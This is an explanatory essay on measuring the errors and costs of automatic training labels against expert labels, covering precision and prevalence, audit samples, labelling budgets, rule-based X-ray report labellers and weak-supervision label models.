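# Checking automatic training labels against expert judgement: cost, sample size and the decision to use them

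## Expert labels, automatic labels and how their errors are counted

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples. A label is the answer attached to a training item, such as "on topic" for a web page, "correct" for a solution to an algebra problem or "fracture present" for an X-ray. Training adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels, so the model also learns the labels' mistakes. People qualified to judge the items tend to give the best labels, but they are slow and expensive. Rules and other models can label millions of items cheaply, but the number and kind of their errors are unknown. Checking automatic labels against expert judgement means counting those errors on a small sample and deciding whether the labels are good enough to train on.

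### Where labels enter the training of a large model

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Prediction needs no labels, but choosing the text does. To train models that lack the biology someone might use to build a weapon, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had to mark each of about 410 million documents "keep" or "remove". At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found the harmful documents with a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes. Other filters select for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) analyses the popular method, which trains a classifier to tell a small, high-quality collection from ordinary pretraining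 data, scores every document with it and keeps only the top scorers.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, and developers use labels to decide which pairs to include. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind the Swiss language model Apertus did this. Volunteers labelled samples through a web application, the team tried several classifiers on those samples, and the classifier it chose labelled the complete dataset.

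In reinforcement learning, the label is a reward given by a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes programs that compare the final answer with a key, programs that run the model's code against tests, and language models that read the answer and judge it. There are too many answers to mark by hand. Even the small arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) needed 256 marks at every training step.

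### Who or what gives the label

An expert label comes from a person qualified to judge the item, such as a radiologist for an X-ray. An automatic label comes from rules or a model, without a person looking at the item. A rule is often a labelling function, a small program that either votes for a label or abstains. For example, one might vote "on topic" for any page with two terms from a list of virus names and abstain on the rest. The procedure that turns raw items into automatic labels is the labelling pipeline, and it may combine several inexpensive steps in sequence. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for 6,178 listed terms. In the fuller version of their pipeline, any document with two or more of those terms went on to a small classifier. The classifier was trained on 198,184 documents, of which 74,272 were papers that subject experts had sorted for an earlier benchmark.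 Language models had rewritten or labelled the rest.

A team that needs labels for millions of items can typically pay experts to look at only a few hundred, so it has to extend expert judgement in this way. Published checks are sometimes smaller still. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the building of an Arabic language model, uses 52 labelled examples to compare three classifiers trained to separate good web text from bad. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduce text datasets and found that published error rates tend to be based on samples too small for a sound conclusion.

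People also make labelling mistakes. Klie and colleagues list estimates of the share of wrong labels in widely used datasets, from 5.8% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to 30% in GoEmotions, which sorts text by emotion. Automatic labels are therefore compared with the reference label, the expert label that stands once the experts have settled their disagreements. An automatic label counts as an error when it differs from the reference label.

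### Counting errors on one table

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are on topic. An automatic labeller flags 110 documents as on topic, and 90 of those flags are right. It has therefore wrongly flagged 20 documents, missed 10 that are on topic, and correctly left 880 unflagged.

| | Reference label: on topic | Reference label: off topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller flags the document | 90 true positives | 20 false positives | 110 |
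| Labeller does not flag it | 10 false negatives | 880 true negatives | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual name for such a table is a confusion matrix. It presumes, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* points out, that every case lies fully in one of the two classes, so somebody has to rule on the page that is half about virology before it can enter the count. A false positive is an off-topic document with a flag, and a false negative is an on-topic document without one. Four ratios then summarise the table:

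- Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserve the flag: 90 / 110, or 82%.
- Recall is the share of on-topic documents that the labeller finds: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all documents with the right label: (90 + 880) / 1,000, or 97%.
- Prevalence is the share of all documents that are truly on topic: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures when the class of interest is rare. A labeller that flags nothing gets the 900 off-topic documents right, so it is 90% accurate, but its recall is zero.

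Precision has a different weakness, which is that it moves with prevalence. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for medical imaging, warns readers to check that the prevalence in a study matches that of the population they care about. The dependence is easy to write down. Call the share of off-topic documents that get a flag the false positive rate; here it is 20 / 900, or 2.2%. Then

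precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

If only 1% of the documents in a collection are on topic, the same labeller, with the same error rates, finds 9 of the 10 on-topic documents in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 22 others. Its precision drops from 82% to 29%, while its accuracy rises slightly, to almost 98%.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* illustrates these points with real data. On one of the evaluation mixes it had a recall of 98%, a precision of 44% and an accuracy of 55%. About 36% of the documents in that mix were on topic, so flagging nothing would have been 64% accurate. The list still suited a team that was much more worried about missing relevant documents than about removing others needlessly, and removing everything it flagged lowered the trained models' scores on general-knowledge tests by less than one percentage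 point. The 44% precision does not carry over to the full corpus, because the off-topic documents in the mix came largely from biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged, which are much harder to tell apart from on-topic documents than ordinary web text is. In pretraining the list flagged 8.4% of all documents. If 1% of all documents there were on topic, its precision could not have exceeded about 12%.

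A team can usually raise a classifier's recall by accepting lower precision. Most classifiers produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the team chooses. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so the classifier removed a document if any part of it scored above that. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even bad classifiers made good filters once the researchers set the threshold for very high recall and trained larger models.

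Measuring recall is harder than measuring precision because it requires checking documents the labeller did not flag. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a safety classifier to grade web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and counted the 4.7% graded 3 or higher as harmful. They then had a stronger model regrade 975 of the documents graded 5. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and put 61% in the two mildest grades. Because this check covered only documents with the worst grade, it does not show how many harmful documents were graded below 3, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures agreement between two models, and an expert might have agreed with either.

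The same four cells apply to verifiers, with "reward" in place of "flag". A false positive is a wrong answer that is rewarded, and a false negative is a right answer that is not. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general-science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Language models used as verifiers tend instead to reward wrong answers. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker made no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model made 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

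Work on rewards mostly reports the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted as correct, while work on filters mostly reports precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. These measures have different denominators, so the same errors can look rare in one and common in the other. In the table above, the 20 mistaken flags are 2.2% of the off-topic documents and 18% of the flagged ones, which gives a false positive rate of 2.2% and a precision of 82%.

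### Random and systematic error

Two labellers with identical error tables can be very different to train on, because the tables don't show whether errors are random or recur systematically on the same kind of item. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives one source of random error, which is that a language model picks its output partly by chance and so may mark the same page "on topic" in one run and "off topic" in the next.

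Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a systematic error in a checker for mathematics answers. The checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. That is sensible for rounding, but 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much. When Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. Overall, it accepted 16.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 18.1%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that covers the true value 95% of the time.) The interval is narrow and correct, but the 16.0% is an average of one group with a rate of 0% and another with a rate of 100%. To see this pattern, someone has to read the errors and sort them by kind.

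The distinction between systematic and random errors matters because a model can learn errors that follow a pattern but not random ones. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, moderate random errors in the reward mostly delayed learning, whereas some systematic false positives kept the model well below its potential or made its performance collapse. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) also reports that, in experiments with heart-ultrasound images, systematic errors in the training outlines did more damage than random ones.

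### The audit sample and the tuning set

Expert labels serve two purposes, which require separate sets of items. A tuning set is a set of expert-labelled items that the team uses to write rules, adjust prompts or choose settings. An audit sample is a random sample of the pipeline's output that experts label only to measure the pipeline's errors.

Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each of which would label 85% of all items correctly, and scores each prompt on the same 100 expert-labelled items. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will on average score about 90%. A team that picks that prompt and reports 90% unintentionally overstates the prompt's accuracy by five points. In practice the gap is smaller, because prompts for the same model tend to mislabel the same items. Fang and colleagues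 call this effect the winner's curse and stress that it requires no model training, only choosing among alternatives on the same data used to report the score.

Rewriting a prompt after reading the mistakes in its labels has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues did this with ten conversations in which students set study goals, and agreement with the experts rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of such an increase may be real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the same ten conversations that were used to revise the prompt.

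In machine learning, a "validation set" is used for tuning. O'Brien and colleagues use the term in that sense, since they used their validation split to improve the prompt for the model that labelled documents and to choose a cut-off for the keyword list. In medicine, and in everyday speech, validating a tool means testing the finished version. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. Both meanings are still in use. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), the researchers refined a prompt on 26 labelled papers and then tested it on 125 others, which they call an independent validation set. They also used that set for a little tuning, because they kept the model's answers only for questions on which it scored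 above 75% there, and a question near that threshold could be kept by luck.

An audit sample must be drawn at random as well as kept out of tuning, because a sample chosen to include more of the rare cases can distort the results. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used 644 chatbot responses judged by a single annotator, with 30% reserved for the final evaluation. The harms of interest were rare, so the researchers chose the responses to include enough of them. The model's labels matched the annotator's 92.4% of the time across the 644, but the paper notes that this figure does not estimate accuracy in the population at large. For example, the labeller in the table above would have 98% precision on a sample that was half on topic, but it has 82% on the collection it has to label.

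Once a team has used the errors in an audit sample to repair its labelling pipeline, that sample has become tuning data. The team needs to draw a new sample to get an unbiased measure of the repaired pipeline.

Suppose a team knows roughly what each kind of label costs and has paid experts to check a few hundred items. Should it train on the automatic labels?

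## Estimating what each kind of label costs

A team can estimate the cost of each option before it labels the full dataset. It needs the experts' hourly rate, the minutes they take per item (a pilot of a few dozen items will give a rough figure) and the price of running a model.

### The cost model

The cost of expert labelling is

expert cost = n × k × p,

where n is the number of items, k is the number of experts who label each item, and p is the price of one label: the hourly rate times the minutes per label, divided by 60.

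An automatic pipeline has a fixed cost and a running cost:

automatic cost = F + n × c.

F covers the expert hours that go into rules or prompts, the computing needed to set the pipeline up, and the audit. The running cost, c, is the computing for one more item, usually a small fraction of a cent. The two options cost the same when the number of items is

n* = F / (k × p − c).

Below n* it is cheaper to pay the experts, and above it the pipeline is cheaper.

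Suppose a team has 100,000 items, each of which takes an expert three minutes to label, and experts cost $100 an hour. Each label costs $5, so labelling every item once costs $500,000. For the automatic pipeline, experts spend 80 hours on rules ($8,000), and two experts each label a 500-item audit sample (1,000 labels, or $5,000). The total is $13,000, plus a little for computing. Ignoring computing, the pipeline breaks even at 13,000 / 5, or 2,600 items.

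The result is sensitive to k and to the number of audits. If the items are hard enough to need three experts each, expert labelling costs $1.5 million and the break-even point falls below 900 items. But each repair to the pipeline adds another audit. With three audits instead of one, the fixed cost is $23,000 and the break-even point is 4,600 items.

These estimates leave out the harm done by wrong labels. The pipeline in the example saves $487,000. If it mislabels 10,000 more items than the experts would, it still saves money overall only if each extra error does less than about $49 of damage on average. That damage is hard to estimate in dollars beforehand because it depends on how many noisy labels are needed to replace one clean label.

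### What experts charge for their time

*The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs of listings on the platforms it tracks, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. Medians vary widely between platforms. For medicine and nursing, Handshake AI advertised a median of $180 an hour and Invisible $37. For law, the medians ran from $20 to $141. These are advertised rates, and a platform that hires mostly in low-wage countries will tend to have a lower median. At the top of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg for offers of $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers.

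Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, paid contractors an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Kim's investment-research profile *Mercor*. It was then paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total, which rose to more than $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 people, by August 2026 (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). The buyer also pays the platform's margin. Mercor kept roughly 30% of what its first client paid, when it still recruited software developers. At that margin, a buyer would pay about $121 an hour for an expert who earns $85.

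Research teams in other countries pay far less. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal advice, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid physicians in Bangladesh 360 to 450 taka an hour (about $3 to $4) to write and check questions, which was 4% to 30% above the full entry-level pay of a government doctor.

Differences in experts' hourly rates greatly change the total cost but barely move the break-even point. When computing is almost free, nearly all the fixed cost is expert time, so the hourly rate cancels out. In the example, writing the rules takes 80 hours and the audit takes 50. An expert could label 2,600 items in those 130 hours at three minutes each, so the break-even point is about 2,600 items whether the expert earns $15 or $400 an hour. The rate no longer cancels out if someone paid at a different rate, such as an engineer, writes the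 rules.

### What an expert label has cost in medicine, law and mathematics

The three minutes in the example are close to what medical projects report. In *S-Chain* (2025), a set of brain scans, doctors needed an estimated 600 hours for 12,000 images, or three minutes per image. In *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees took an average of 3.28 minutes to answer an exam question and mark which sentences of the patient's description mattered. The standard deviation was 3.41 minutes, so a handful of timed items would give a poor estimate. At least three trainees labelled each question, which brings the time per question to about ten minutes, or $16 at $100 an hour.

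Some teams pay by the item. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per item. Checking a medical claim against the research literature takes longer. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), experts spent about 20 minutes on each claim and earned $22 to $35 an hour, which comes to $7 to $12 per claim. To find these experts, the team collected 117 proposals over four weeks, tested 19 candidates and hired five.

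The cost of legal experts' work varies widely with the task. Korean legal experts earned about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 question-and-answer items for *KoBLEX* (2025), or just under a dollar each, and could do the work in about two and a half hours. For *PLawBench* (2026), Chinese experts wrote the questions and reference answers, and each item took three hours on average and cost over 100 yuan (about $14) in labour.

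The most famous figure comes from *CUAD* (2021), which values its more than 13,000 expert annotations of over 500 contracts at over $2 million, or about $150 per annotation. The estimate assumes at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour, which gives a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million. But $500 is what a large US law firm bills its clients, and many of the annotators were law students, so the $2 million is closer to a replacement value than to a sum anyone paid. For *ACORD* (2025), a later set of contract clauses, students earned $20 to $35 an hour, while 12 experienced attorneys worked for free, with two of them rating every pair of clauses. A budget based on ACORD's cash costs would leave out most of the expert time.

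In mathematics, experts spend the time reading proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking each step of model-written solutions, including three rounds of review after the first marking. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 expert graders spent more than 1,000 hours in total. At $100 an hour, these would cost at least $50,000 and $100,000. For single questions, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) multiplies typical rates by typical times, as in the formula for p. A graduate-level science question takes about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58, and a problem from a hard US school competition takes about 12 minutes, or $9 to $20. These estimates are for solving a problem from scratch, which takes much longer than checking an answer against a key.

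Nearly all such figures need two corrections. The first is for labels that are paid for and then discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who judged whether "they" meant one person or several cost $41 per 100 examples. After the researchers discarded the work of the less reliable crowdworkers, the cost rose to $93 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost $69.

The second correction is for k, which is easy to get wrong. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of having people label 42,000 lines at A$87,500, with three annotators per song, each labelling 120 lines an hour at A$25 an hour. At those rates, one pass costs A$8,750 and three passes cost A$26,250, so the published total is the cost of ten passes.

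### Human data against computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that AI developers spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling in 2024 as on the marginal computing for that year's leading models. They compared the total estimated revenue of labelling firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the total reported cost of the final training runs of models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

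The computing side is the narrower of the two because, as Zhu and Kang state, it leaves out the data centres and all the research and trial runs before the final run. The labelling side uses the firms' revenue, which includes everything they sold to any customer, even work for models that never came out, but excludes labelling by the developers' own staff. The revenue is at least of the right order of magnitude, since Kim gives $870 million for Scale and $1.2 billion for Surge in 2024. I read the 3.1 as evidence that human data is a major cost of a frontier model, not as a measurement of the ratio.

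Zhu and Kang add two cases in which the computing cost is public. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 training samples. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, cost $360 in computing and used 600 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost 28 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. These ratios depend heavily on the assumed price. At the $5 of the worked example, MiniMax-M1's samples would cost $700,000, or 1.4 times the computing. The true price is probably higher than $5, because an expert has to write a problem with a checkable answer as well as label it. SkyRL-SQL's 600 samples are far below the example's break-even point, so in that case a team should pay the experts.

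### The price of a label from a language model

Developers of language models charge by the token, the word fragment a model reads and writes, so c is the number of input tokens times the input price plus the number of output tokens times the output price. For short texts, c is very small. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid $28 to have GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, about $0.001 per comment, compared with $0.083 for crowdworkers. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports that 143,933 classifications by GPT-5 cost about $104, or $0.0007 each.

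The choice of model affects the cost of a label more than the choice of task does. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) estimates prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label across 48 models and nine language tasks. For German restaurant reviews, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost per sentence at no more than $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own machines and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per sentence, so GPT-5.2 Pro saved less than half. At $0.36 an item, computing would add $36,000 to the worked example, nearly three times the fixed cost, but would raise the break-even point only from 2,600 items to 2,800.

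Long documents also narrow the cost gap between model and human labels. GPT-4o read about 257,000 tokens and wrote about 52,000 to extract data from each research paper on concrete, which cost $1.17, according to *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026). A person paid $20 an hour would take 21.6 minutes per paper, which would cost $7.20.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* criticises researchers for treating fees as the whole cost, and uses that $104 as its example. Hakimi and colleagues left the cost of designing the task out of both sides of their comparison, and they still needed 1,200 comments with several human labels each to test the result. The running cost also stops being small if people check every item. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the model fees were under one yuan, but human raters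 then checked every file, which took 21 of the workflow's 24 hours. The workflow saved 65% of the estimated 69 hours needed by hand, but the cost of checking still grows with every file.

### Step-by-step grading, where automatic labels are expensive

A process reward model marks each step of a solution, so its training labels must identify the first wrong step. Human annotators made the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K, which cover 75,000 solutions. A common automatic alternative is to have a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and to label the step sound if the completions tend to reach the right answer.

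Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, calculated how many tokens it takes to label a solution by sampling completions from each step. Their solutions averaged 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, and a completion from a random step is about half a solution long. With eight completions per step, that makes 8.8 × 8 × 625 / 2, or about 22,000 tokens per solution. A reasoning model that reads the whole solution once and identifies the first error writes about 1,900. The recipe behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an earlier process reward model, used both methods on 860,000 solutions, which takes about 20.7 billion tokens. At $10 per million, GPT-5's output price in 2025, that would cost $207,000, though open models are cheaper to run.

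Their own method, ActPRM, labels only some solutions, using only the reasoning model. The process reward model being trained first scores each solution with several scoring heads. If the heads are confident and agree, ActPRM leaves the solution unlabelled. In a test on 100,000 solutions, it matched training on the full set with half the labels. On a pool of about 1.06 million, it skipped 47%. Duan and colleagues put its total labelling cost at 6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's and 20% of UniversalPRM's, though their own formulas give nearer 23% for the second figure. UniversalPRM runs a judge model four times per solution. The final ActPRM model scored slightly higher than both on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step.

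Most of the 94% reduction in tokens relative to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM comes from dropping the eight completions. A single pass by the reasoning model over all 860,000 solutions would already have cut tokens by 92%. The estimates include only the tokens that models write, so they leave out the tokens the judge reads and the computation needed to score a million solutions to find the uncertain ones.

Cheaper labels still need an audit. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) takes eight model votes on each proof and checks the results against human marks on 600 proofs. The human markers accepted 91% of the proofs that received eight "no error" votes, but only 68% of those that received seven. If an expert takes half an hour per proof and charges $100 an hour, marking all 600 once costs $30,000, which could easily be more than the model votes cost.

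## Building an automatic labeller

Experts have to put their knowledge into an automatic labeller before it can be used. They can write rules, label examples to train a classifier, or write questions for a language model to answer. The choice affects which items the labeller gets wrong and what each label costs.

### Hand-written rules for X-ray reports

When a radiologist reads an X-ray, they usually write a report. A program can extract the findings from the report and attach them to the image as labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) did this for 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Its labeller uses the report's "Impression" section, which summarises the findings, to mark each of 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or blank.

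The labeller first searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled to cover the different ways of naming each observation. It then classifies each mention by checking it against one set of uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then a second set of uncertainty rules. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Finally, the labeller combines the mentions of each observation. The observation is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank.

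On one real report, the labeller produced these labels and left most other observations blank:

| Phrase in the report | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" | Enlarged heart region | Negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" | Lung opacity | Positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia | Uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation | Negative |
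| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture | Positive |

The order of the rules matters for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). A negation rule matches "exclude" followed by a finding, so on its own it would mark the pneumothorax as absent. The labeller therefore tests for "cannot exclude" first and marks the pneumothorax as uncertain. Other phrases are ambiguous even to a careful reader, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal or an enlarged heart.

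Because the labeller defaults to positive, a negation the rule-writers did not foresee becomes a false positive. The labeller leaves a finding blank if the report describes it in words that are not on the list or mentions it only outside the Impression section.

To measure these errors, two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports from patients whose studies had played no part in developing the labeller, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Irvin and colleagues scored the labeller with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

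F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A labeller with 82% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.86. The CheXpert labeller's average F1 across the observations was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. It scored 0.76 on uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, compared with 0.17 for an earlier labeller built for another large X-ray collection. Its lowest score was 0.29, for uncertain lung opacity. That score is probably based on about two dozen reports, because the labeller marked lung opacity uncertain in only 2.3% of the training studies.

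All these scores measure whether the labeller understood the report. They do not show whether the report was right about the X-ray.

The team also has to decide what to do with uncertain labels, which can be common. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), 12.8% of the training studies were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive. Irvin and colleagues compared several ways of handling these labels by AUC, the chance that the trained model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUC, 0.932 against 0.899. The test had only 200 studies and the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences may be due to chance. A later labeller, CheXbert, replaced the rules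 with a language model trained on the rules' output and a small number of expert labels.

### Combining many weak rules

Polishing rules until each is reliable takes a long time. *Data Programming* (2016) proposed that experts instead write many rough rules and use a statistical model to estimate how far to trust each one. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented the first complete system for this approach. Its users write the rules, called labelling functions, in ordinary code. For example, one function checks whether a sentence from a medical paper reports that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the function labels the sentence "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it gives no label.

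Running all the functions on all the items gives a matrix of votes, with a row for each item and a column for each function. Suppose three functions label web pages as on topic for virology (+1) or off topic (−1), or abstain (0). Function A looks up the website in a subject directory, function B checks for the word "virus", and function C checks for the words "infection" and "host".

| Page | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Majority vote |
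|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes on influenza | +1 | +1 | +1 | On topic |
| Recipe blog | −1 | −1 | −1 | Off topic |
| News story about a flu vaccine | 0 | +1 | −1 | Tie |
| Table of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria | +1 | −1 | −1 | Off topic (wrong) |
| Guide to removing computer viruses | −1 | +1 | +1 | On topic (wrong) |

Majority vote gives all three rules the same weight, so it can't settle the tie, and it gets the last two pages wrong because two inaccurate rules outvote an accurate one. If the team knew that rule A was far more accurate than the others, it could use A's label when the rules disagree. A label model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree with one another, without expert labels.

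Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short way to do it. Write v for a rule's vote and Y for the true label, both +1 or −1. (Leave abstentions aside for now.) The product v × Y is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average, a, is

a = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Nobody knows Y, but it drops out when two rules are multiplied together, because Y × Y is always 1:

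(v_A × Y) × (v_B × Y) = v_A × v_B.

If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the average of the product on the left is a_A × a_B. The average of v_A × v_B is the share of pages on which the rules agree minus the share on which they disagree, and anyone can count that. Three rules therefore give three equations with three unknowns:

a_A × a_B = E_AB, a_A × a_C = E_AC, a_B × a_C = E_BC,

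where E is agreement minus disagreement for each pair. The solution for rule A is

a_A = √(E_AB × E_AC / E_BC).

Suppose A and B agree on 72.5% of pages, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 60%. Then E_AB is 0.45, E_AC is 0.36 and E_BC is 0.20, so a_A = √(0.45 × 0.36 / 0.20) = 0.9. Dividing E_AB and E_AC by 0.9 gives a_B = 0.5 and a_C = 0.4. The estimated accuracies of A, B and C are 95%, 75% and 70%. With more than three rules, Fu and colleagues solve the equations for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median for each rule.

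Agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish accurate rules from inaccurate ones. Three rules with accuracies of 5%, 25% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as three with accuracies of 95%, 75% and 70%, so the method has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

The team then uses the accuracies to turn each row of votes into a probability. For the table of genomes, A votes +1 and the others vote −1. The chance of those votes is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.071 if the page is on topic, and 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.026 if it is off topic. If half of all pages are on topic, the probability that this one is on topic is 0.071 / (0.071 + 0.026), or 73%. If only 10% of pages are on topic, the same votes give 23%, so the label depends heavily on the prevalence, which the team has to supply or estimate.

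The final step trains a model on these probabilities. A page with a probability of 73% contributes 0.73 times the loss for "on topic" plus 0.27 times the loss for "off topic", so doubtful labels push the model less strongly toward either answer. The trained model can also label pages that no rule labels, because it learns from the whole text, not only the words the rules check.

Estimating the accuracies helps in some tasks and makes little difference in others. Ratner and colleagues report an average gain of 5.81% in the final model's performance over giving every rule equal weight, and they built an optimiser that skips the estimation when majority vote should do as well. Lison, Barnes and Hubin (2021), in *skweak*, found a larger gain using 52 labelling functions to find dates, amounts and the names of people, companies and places in 318 newspaper articles. Majority vote had an F1 of 0.62,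 and their label model had 0.75.

### When rules share mistakes

Rules B and C both mislabel the guide to computer viruses because it contains "virus", "infection" and "host". If there are many such pages, B and C agree more often than independent rules would, and this extra agreement makes the equations overestimate their accuracy.

Keep the true accuracies at 95%, 75% and 70%, but let B and C agree on 80% of pages instead of 60%. E_BC rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the estimate for rule A falls to √(0.45 × 0.36 / 0.60) = 0.52, an accuracy of 76%. The extreme case is a rule C that is simply a copy of B:

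| Rule | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if B and C agree on 80% of pages | Estimate if C is a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (truly 95% accurate) | 95% | 76% | 73% |
| B (truly 75% accurate) | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| C (truly 70% accurate, or 75% as a copy) | 70% | 85% | 100% |

With the copy in place, the label model always follows B and C and gets 75% of pages right, although rule A alone would have got 95%. Majority vote does no better, since B and C always outvote A. Adding more pages only makes the wrong estimates more precise.

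There are ways to correct for this, but most of them need someone to say which rules are related. Fu and colleagues take a map of the dependencies from the user, or estimate one from the votes. Snorkel estimates correlations as part of its label model. Lison and colleagues shrink the weight of each rule that overlaps with others:

weight = exp(−γ × sum of overlaps),

where the sum runs over the rules known to be correlated with it, each overlap is the recall of one rule measured against the other, and γ sets the strength of the correction. A rule with no known relatives keeps a weight of 1. This works well for rules that one programmer has built on top of another, since the connection is visible in the code. It's harder to spot two experts' rules that fail on the same unusual pages, and a team would normally find those only by comparing the labels with expert judgement.

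The three equations also assume that a rule is right equally often for on-topic and off-topic pages, which is seldom true of keyword rules. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their pretraining filter on a mix that included web pages, the keyword list correctly labelled about 98% of the on-topic documents but only about 31% of the off-topic ones. Lison and colleagues note that a single accuracy per rule is a poor fit for such sources, and their label model separately estimates how each rule votes under each true label.

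### Rules from clinicians and rules from language models

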